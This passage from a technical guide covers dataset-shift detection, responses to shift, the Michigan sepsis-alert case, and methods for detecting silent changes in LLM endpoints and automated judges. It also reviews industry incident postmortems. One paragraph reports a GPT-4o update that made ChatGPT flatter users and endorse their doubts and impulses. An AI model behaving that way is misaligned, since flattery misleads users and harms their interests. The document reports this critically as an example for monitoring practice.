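The new method was usually the most accurate, though on the loan data it was slightly worse than assuming no change. An error of 0.07 or 0.08 is large enough to hide a moderate decline. The estimates of how much a repair would improve performance had smaller errors, and reweighting for the current population made them more accurate for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure.

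A simulated 12-week deployment shows how a team could use these estimates. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting the payment categories would have helped the most. In week 9, correcting a change in currency units would have helped the most, but without the reweighting the method would have rated that repair as slightly harmful. In week 12, refreshing a stale table would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have wrongly predicted fewer departures but missed more real ones.

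The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. It relies on reweighting, which cannot reproduce a change in how people with the same features behave. The main experiments gave the method a correct list of the faults, which a real team would have to compile itself. With four faults at once, the estimates got worse as the number of unidentified faults rose. Nobody has yet tested the method on real incidents.

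### Identifying the type of shift

When the records are sound, the remedy depends on the type of shift. Under label shift, a simple formula can correct a model's probabilities. Let $p$ be the model's probability that a patient has a disease, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of patients who had the disease before and have it now. If the model was calibrated before the shift, the corrected probability $p'$ is given by

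$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}/(1-\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

If pneumonia rises from 4% of patients to 20%, the last factor is 6, and a probability of 10% becomes 40%. But suppose pneumonia is still at 4% and a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy. The model's scores rise, and a team that mistakes this for label shift could estimate a prevalence of 20%. The formula would then raise scores that are already too high even further.

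Roschewitz and colleagues built a method to distinguish these cases in medical images without new labels. When their combined test of the model's outputs and general image embeddings detects a shift, the method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs, then resamples the labelled reference images to match. In the pneumonia example, it would draw a reference set in which 20% of images show the disease.

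The method then compares the embeddings again. If the difference is no longer significant, it attributes the shift to prevalence alone. If the difference persists, the images themselves have changed, and the method checks the model's outputs to see whether prevalence has changed too. It reports both prevalence shift and covariate shift if the outputs differed before the resampling but not after. Otherwise, it reports only covariate shift.

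With 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts on average. When both the proportion of women and the prevalence changed, it was right 75% of the time. Small samples are a particular risk because a real change in the images may not reach significance after the resampling. The method also has no category for concept shift, which it could not recognise without labels.

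Covariate shift can have different causes that need different responses, and the method can't tell a new scanner from a new group of patients. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding records such as scanner type and patient age. Rabanser and colleagues also found it useful to look at the cases that a domain classifier ranked most and least unusual. If the most unusual X-rays all have the same dark border, a radiographer may recognise the machine. However, the ranking illustrates the shift as a whole and doesn't prove that any single image is abnormal.

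### Choosing a response

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues match common causes of shift in hospitals with responses. The examples below come from the letter and its supplement.

| Cause | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| New software | A hospital changed its record system, and a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse | Correct how the data map to the model's inputs, retrain, or both |
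| New codes | When US diagnosis codes changed, one in six categories became at least 20% more or less common at once | Retrain if the old and new codes don't correspond |
| New treatment | Statins made predictions of heart disease inaccurate | Retrain on data from after the change |
| Change in how common a disease is | A pneumonia model did poorly at hospitals with different pneumonia rates | Recalibrate, and retrain if necessary |
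| Season | Influenza peaks in winter | Retrain to allow for the season, or use different models at different times of year |
| New disease | COVID-19 | Switch the model off temporarily or retrain it, depending on the cause |

**Repair** is the right response when the records are wrong. In the new record system case, changing the data input was enough to make the model work again. Shankar and colleagues warn that a repair can backfire if the model has already been retrained on the faulty data. The team then also has to restore a model from before the fault or retrain on corrected data.

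**Recalibration** adjusts the model's probabilities and needs far less data than retraining. It suits a model that still ranks cases well, as the *C. difficile* model did after a year. But the usual corrections keep cases in the same order, so they can't fix a model that now ranks the wrong patients highest.

**Retraining** is necessary when the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or when the model receives kinds of input that were missing from its training data. It requires enough labeled examples from after the change. Retraining on corrupted data is a mistake because the model then learns the fault.

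*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that retrains a model only if a detector has found drift, at least 70% of the training window has labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person. A new model first handles a fifth of the cases, then all of them, while the old one stays in reserve. The system goes back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse or the inputs look corrupted.

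These safeguards often worsened the overall score. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, a simpler policy, retraining either on a schedule or after every drift alarm, scored best on each of 13 data streams. Removing the staged release improved the results on 11 of them. At the default settings, a full cycle takes about 6,400 observations, more than half of them in the staged release, and the outdated model handles most cases until the second stage. When one retraining counted as much as 100 wrong predictions, the safeguards beat retraining after every alarm on five streams.

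The safeguards did worse even on a stream with subtly corrupted data, the situation the researchers had designed the rollback for. A team that can retrain cheaply and tolerate an occasional bad model may therefore do better without them. But the score counted every wrong prediction equally, so it is weak evidence about whether a hospital should go without them when one bad release could injure patients.

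**Falling back** to another model keeps a service running while engineers look for the cause. One engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* switched to a simpler model whenever the main one failed, if the simpler one was still performing within a set range. An older version of the same model does not help if it relies on the same broken column. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) instead recommends training substitutes that each leave out one or more groups of features, and measuring their performance in advance. Three groups of features allow six substitutes, but a team needs to keep only the few that perform best.

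**Withdrawing the model** makes sense when it may be doing harm and no tested substitute exists. Withdrawal takes effect immediately and is easy to reverse, but users lose the model's help.

**Accepting the shift** and updating the reference data is appropriate when labels show that the risk is still within the tolerance. But small losses can add up. If the tolerance is three percentage points and the team accepts four shifts that each raise the error rate by two, the error rate rises by eight points even though no single shift exceeded the tolerance. A team can prevent this by updating the reference data for the drift test while still measuring harm against the original error rate.

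### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn staff about sepsis. According to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 on the chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and the hospital set alerts to trigger at a score of 6. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off because nurses had reported getting too many.

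Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, describe this as a concept shift. The model had learned to associate fever with bacterial sepsis, but many patients on the wards now had fevers caused by a virus.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured the change at Michigan and three other hospital systems. The table gives combined daily figures, counted from each system's first COVID-19 case.

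| Week | Patients | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the increase arose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only from 9% to about 14%. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were more seriously ill, from a model that misread COVID-19, or from both. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so we can't tell from their figures how much each contributed.

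The hospital did not need to settle the question before acting. There was no sign of a data fault to repair, and a few weeks of the pandemic could hardly have supplied enough labels to retrain or recalibrate the model. Raising the threshold would have reduced alerts, but would not have helped if the model was now ranking the wrong patients highest. Even correct alerts could have misled staff, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. The hospital probably lost little by switching the model off because, as Wong and colleagues note, no sepsis warning system had been shown to reliably improve patients' outcomes.

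An automatic monitor might have detected the change sooner if it had tracked the share of patients with an alert, which rose from 9% to 11% in the first week after the first case. A monitor that tracked only the number of alerts would have missed the change, because that number fell slightly. Finlayson and colleagues also want hospitals to make it easy for staff to report problems, as the nurses did here. For models moving to a new setting, they suggest a silent trial, in which the model produces scores that clinicians don't see. A hospital could use the same kind of trial to check a suspended model against patients' outcomes before turning its alerts back on.

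## Monitoring language models for drift

A language model can get worse in ways that are hard to measure. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but many different replies to a customer's complaint might be acceptable, and a fluent, polite reply can still be false. The same request can also get different answers, because the model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated. Two different answers to the same question are therefore not evidence that the model has changed.

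Many companies use a language model by sending requests to an *endpoint*, an address on a provider's servers that goes with a model's name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways the provider can change what the endpoint returns. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes the infrastructure, the safety filters or the default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name or removes it. Either can happen without notice, and *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may then differ from the one in use.

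If answers get worse, the requests may have become harder or the model may have become worse, and these problems have different remedies. A team therefore needs to measure the requests, the model and the quality of the answers separately.

### Changes in what users ask

A team can monitor requests by embedding each one and comparing recent embeddings with those from a reference period, using a two-sample test such as maximum mean discrepancy. The embedding model has to stay fixed, because a new version would change the embeddings even if the requests stayed the same.

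A test on whole embeddings doesn't show what changed, so it helps to sort the reference requests into topics and count how many new requests fall nearest to each. Suppose a shop's assistant receives 1,000 requests a week across 50 topics, and the share about refunds rises from 4% in the reference week to 8% in a later week. The p-value for this change is about 0.0002, which is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.001 for 50 topics. Someone can then read a few refund requests to find out why the share rose.

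Rare changes are harder to detect. If five of the 1,000 requests concern a dangerous fault in a new product, the program will assign them to the nearest existing topics, and no topic's count will change noticeably. Recording each request's distance from its nearest topic can help someone notice such cases.

Embeddings of requests also can't reveal concept shift. If the shop raises its delivery price, customers will ask about it in the same words as before, but an assistant that quotes the old price will be wrong.

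Most changes in requests are harmless, such as when students return in September or shoppers ask about gifts in December. Tests on embeddings react to many of these changes, so an alarm about requests is mainly useful for choosing which answers to check. An alarm may also reflect the model's own performance, because people who get a poor answer often rephrase the question and try again. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked how to document how users change their behaviour in response to a system.

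### Testing whether the model has changed

Sending the same prompts repeatedly removes the effect of changing requests. The answers still vary even when the model doesn't, so the test has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set this up as a two-sample test. It compares a sample of the endpoint's current answers with a sample from a reference, such as the same endpoint last month or a copy of an open model on the user's own computer.

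They use maximum mean discrepancy with a simple measure of similarity between two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt:

$$\kappa(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

The similarity measure counts the positions, out of $L$, at which the two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "The flight leaves at nine" and "The flight departs at nine" match at four positions. Adding "Today" to the start of one would reduce the matches to zero. Because the measure compares one position at a time, a test based on it responds only to changes in how often each token appears at each position, and can miss changes in how often particular tokens appear together.

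In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts to have the model continue passages from Wikipedia, and collected ten answers of at most 50 tokens to each. At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against two kinds of change. One was *quantization*, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save computing costs, and the other was a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantization. It also detected further training on computer code more than half the time, although the test prompts had nothing to do with code.

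In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models, for less than \$1 each. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, while chance alone would produce one or two such results at a 5% significance level. Some differed more from the published model than an entirely different model would have.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers of well-known models and found answers that differed from the official ones. It warns, however, that a pass doesn't prove that an endpoint serves the official model, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

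#### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some endpoints return the probabilities behind each token as well as the token itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, exploit this with a prompt that consists of the single letter "x" and a reply of one token. They record the logarithm of the probability of each likely first token, average it over ten requests, and compute

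$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{\text{ref}} - \bar a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average for token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. If the average for "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.62, that token contributes 0.12 to the sum. The values fluctuate slightly even for identical requests, since a server processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the rounding. A permutation test shows whether $S$ is larger than this fluctuation explains.

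One short prompt can be enough to detect a change because further training or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, which affects its response to almost any prompt. But only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the token probabilities needed for this test.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that detects changes in a model using only the tokens it outputs. B3IT looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. It uses them at the lowest *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is, because a low temperature amplifies small changes in the tokens' scores. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so that each appears half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that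 token's share rises only to 51.2%, but at 0.01 it rises to 99.3%.

1. B3IT sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer.
2. It samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference.
3. At each check, it samples each prompt three more times and measures how far the mix of answers has moved.

The last step needs several prompts. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three samples will all agree a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. With five such prompts, this will happen on all five only about 0.1% of the time.

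The table compares how well the methods detect small, deliberate changes to open models, such as a few steps of further training or removing a few weights. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the method perfectly separates changed from unchanged models. Costs assume hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The benchmark's second version used more models and a wider range of changes, so scores are comparable only within a version.

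| Method | Benchmark version | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | First | 0.92 | \$0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | First | 0.88 | \$332 |
| Model equality testing | First | 0.67 | \$146 |
| B3IT | Second | 0.90 | \$2.20 |
| Model equality testing at temperature 0 | Second | 0.88 | \$67 |

Model equality testing scores lower here than one might expect from its 77.4% power because many of these changes are much smaller than quantization. A team that cares only about large changes may not need the extra sensitivity. But these prices are low enough that cost is no longer a reason to leave an endpoint unmonitored.

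#### Changes found in live endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be stable. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers didn't reply to questions, and two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. The researchers used a strict threshold, flagging a change only at 12 standard deviations above the recent average. They also compared each day with the day before, so a change phased in over several weeks could have escaped notice.

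B3IT found eight lasting changes in 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints. One was clearly confirmed because it matched a notice from the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a more expensive monitor that sends 800 short requests at each check. It embeds the answers, compares them with a baseline and adds up the evidence over time. In trials on a model they controlled, the monitor detected changes of model, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Every comparison uses the same baseline, so an unusual baseline could distort all of them. The published trials included too few checks before each change to estimate a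 false-alarm rate.

In live use, the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed it had switched hardware after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, almost every check of one model set off an alarm. An endpoint that varies this much has no stable baseline, so a team would do better to measure whether the variation affects the answers it receives.

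References can also go out of date. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. The gap in accuracy between the levels varied across four dates about two weeks apart, even though the setup stayed the same. Anyone checking whether a reseller supplies the official model should therefore sample the reseller's model and the official one on the same day.

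Tools that identify language models are poorly suited to detecting changes in them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites one such tool, LLMmap, which can tell 42 model versions apart with eight prompts and over 95% accuracy. LLMmap's designers wanted it to ignore minor changes, which a drift monitor has to detect.

A team should also include prompts from its own application, with requirements that a program can check. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) ran such prompts on several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some versions added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. A database function also passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the paper interprets as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. This is weak evidence, because an unchanged model that passes 90% of the time has a 9% chance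 of passing one day and failing the next. Repeating the prompt 20 times on each day would have given much better evidence.

### Judging the answers

A change in the model may be an improvement, so the team still has to measure quality. Having people grade every answer is too slow, so a common alternative is an *automated judge*, another language model that reads each request and answer and checks whether the answer meets written criteria. These criteria should be specific, for example that the reply states the current refund period and promises nothing outside the company's policy.

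The judge makes mistakes in both directions. If a share $r$ of answers is bad, the judge rejects a share $s$ of the bad answers and a share $f$ of the good ones, and the failure rate it reports is

$$r s + (1 - r) f$$

The table shows how a change in the judge can look like a change in the answers.

| Situation | Bad answers | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | Reported failure rate |
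|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 5% | 80% | 5% | 8.8% |
| Answers get worse | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Judge gets stricter | 5% | 80% | 9% | 12.6% |

In the second row, the real failure rate rises by five points and the reported one by less than four. In the third, the judge has drifted but the answers have not changed. A judge that a company rents from a provider can drift in this way, like any other endpoint. Its verdicts can also change because the style of the answers has changed. If it rates long answers higher, an update that makes the monitored model wordier will appear to improve quality.

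One safeguard is to keep a few hundred old answers and have the judge grade them again at every check. Since those answers never change, any significant change in their failure rate comes from the judge. But this doesn't test how well the judge grades answers to new kinds of request, so people also need to grade some current answers.

A few human grades from the same period can also correct the judge's estimate, as in the prediction-powered monitor of Zhang and colleagues. If the judge becomes stricter, it fails more of both the human-graded answers and the rest, so on average the correction cancels the change.

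Besides their image experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, as it answered questions from five standard datasets, including medical exams and common-sense problems. Each step included one question with a known correct answer and 15 labeled by another model. From step 200, they mixed in harder questions that a larger model had answered incorrectly. The true average risk exceeded the limit at step 280.

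| Labels | Average step of the alarm | Delay after step 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | about 530 | 250 |
| Plus labels from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 | 229 |
| Plus labels from Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 | 218 |
| Plus labels from GPT-4.1 | 450 | 170 |

The strongest labelling model shortened the delay by about a third, and the weakest by less than a tenth. In separate runs without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target.

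Automated labels save a modest amount of human work. At the alarm, the version with Qwen2-VL-7B had used about 500 correct answers and 7,500 automated labels, while the version without automated labels had used about 530 correct answers. GPT-4.1 saved about 80 correct answers. Automated labels are worthwhile if the judge is cheap to run and each day of delay does serious harm, but a team that can collect a few more human grades could get a similar benefit that way.

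The experiment also used questions with definite answers and took its "human" labels from an answer key, so it avoided the hardest part of judging free text, which is that graders may disagree about the same answer, such as a reply to a complaint. When they do, the correction adjusts the estimate toward their average opinion. If the team then switches to stricter graders, measured quality will fall even if the model's answers have not changed. Having the old and new graders assess some of the same answers would show whether the graders caused the drop.

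### What the companies' own monitoring missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives an unusually detailed account of a failure to detect degraded answers. In August and September 2025, three faults in the company's serving systems overlapped. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another caused the model to insert stray tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

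Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish the first reports from normal variation in feedback and did not begin to investigate until late August. Its usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial releases to a small group of users) did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported.

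The routing fault was hard to detect from an average because it affected only 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first. This share reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change to load balancing. Suppose that 5% of answers are normally bad and that a misconfigured server raises this to 25%. At the initial level, the overall rate would rise only to 5.16%, and detecting the rise would take about 116,000 graded answers. In the worst hour, it would take about 340. If answers from the misconfigured servers were graded separately, 16 would be enough, with an alarm at three bad ones. The fault would also have been hard to detect with the fixed-prompt methods, since at the initial level only about six of 800 test requests would have reached a misconfigured server.

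Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live servers. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which needs no judge. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI, its automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. It then said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.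 More data on users' preferences would not have helped, because people can prefer an answer that is bad for them.

In April 2026, Anthropic explained another six weeks of complaints, this time about its programming tool Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes them to three product changes, each of which affected different users at different times. The first lowered the tool's default reasoning effort. In internal tests, this had made results only slightly worse on most tasks and waits much shorter, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users soon found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change.

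The second change was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive", according to Anthropic's account (quoted in Willison, 2026). The third change restricted the instructions that the tool gave the model. Anthropic had fixed everything by 20 April and reset its subscribers' usage limits.

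| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests on wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray tokens | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| ChatGPT: flattery | 25 April 2025 | From 28 April | 3 |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 20 April | Up to 25 |

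The flattery was discovered fastest, probably because it affected almost everyone and was easy to describe. The date given for the wrong-server problem is the date of the first fix, which did not reach all of Anthropic's own services until 16 September.

Neither the model nor the API changed in the Claude Code case, so a monitor that sent fixed prompts to the API would have found nothing. A team that depends on such a tool has to run its test tasks through the tool itself. Even then, short tests would have missed the deletion bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

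### Dividing the work between people and programs

Rao and colleagues asked practitioners about these problems for the NIST report, published in March 2026. They held three workshops, one with 33 specialists from US federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. They catalogued difficulties and opinions but did not test any methods.

Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and how far performance should fall below a baseline before someone acts. They also lacked good reference answers to compare outputs with. One participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when a team reacts to its results more quickly. For instance, a team that adjusts its instructions to the model every week also changes the model's answers every week, so it needs a new reference each time.

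The report leaves open how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring. People may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems, and their time is expensive. User feedback has its own bias, since participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and unhappy users to answer them.

The failures at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest dividing the monitoring between programs and people. Programs can run fixed prompts every hour and grade thousands of answers, with results broken down by server and product version. People are needed to grade a small random sample each week, to check the judge's estimate, and to read complaints, which revealed problems that the companies' tests had missed. Anthropic had the complaints in August 2025 but no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. Recording every change to the model, the instructions and the serving software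 on the same timeline as the complaints would make that connection easier.
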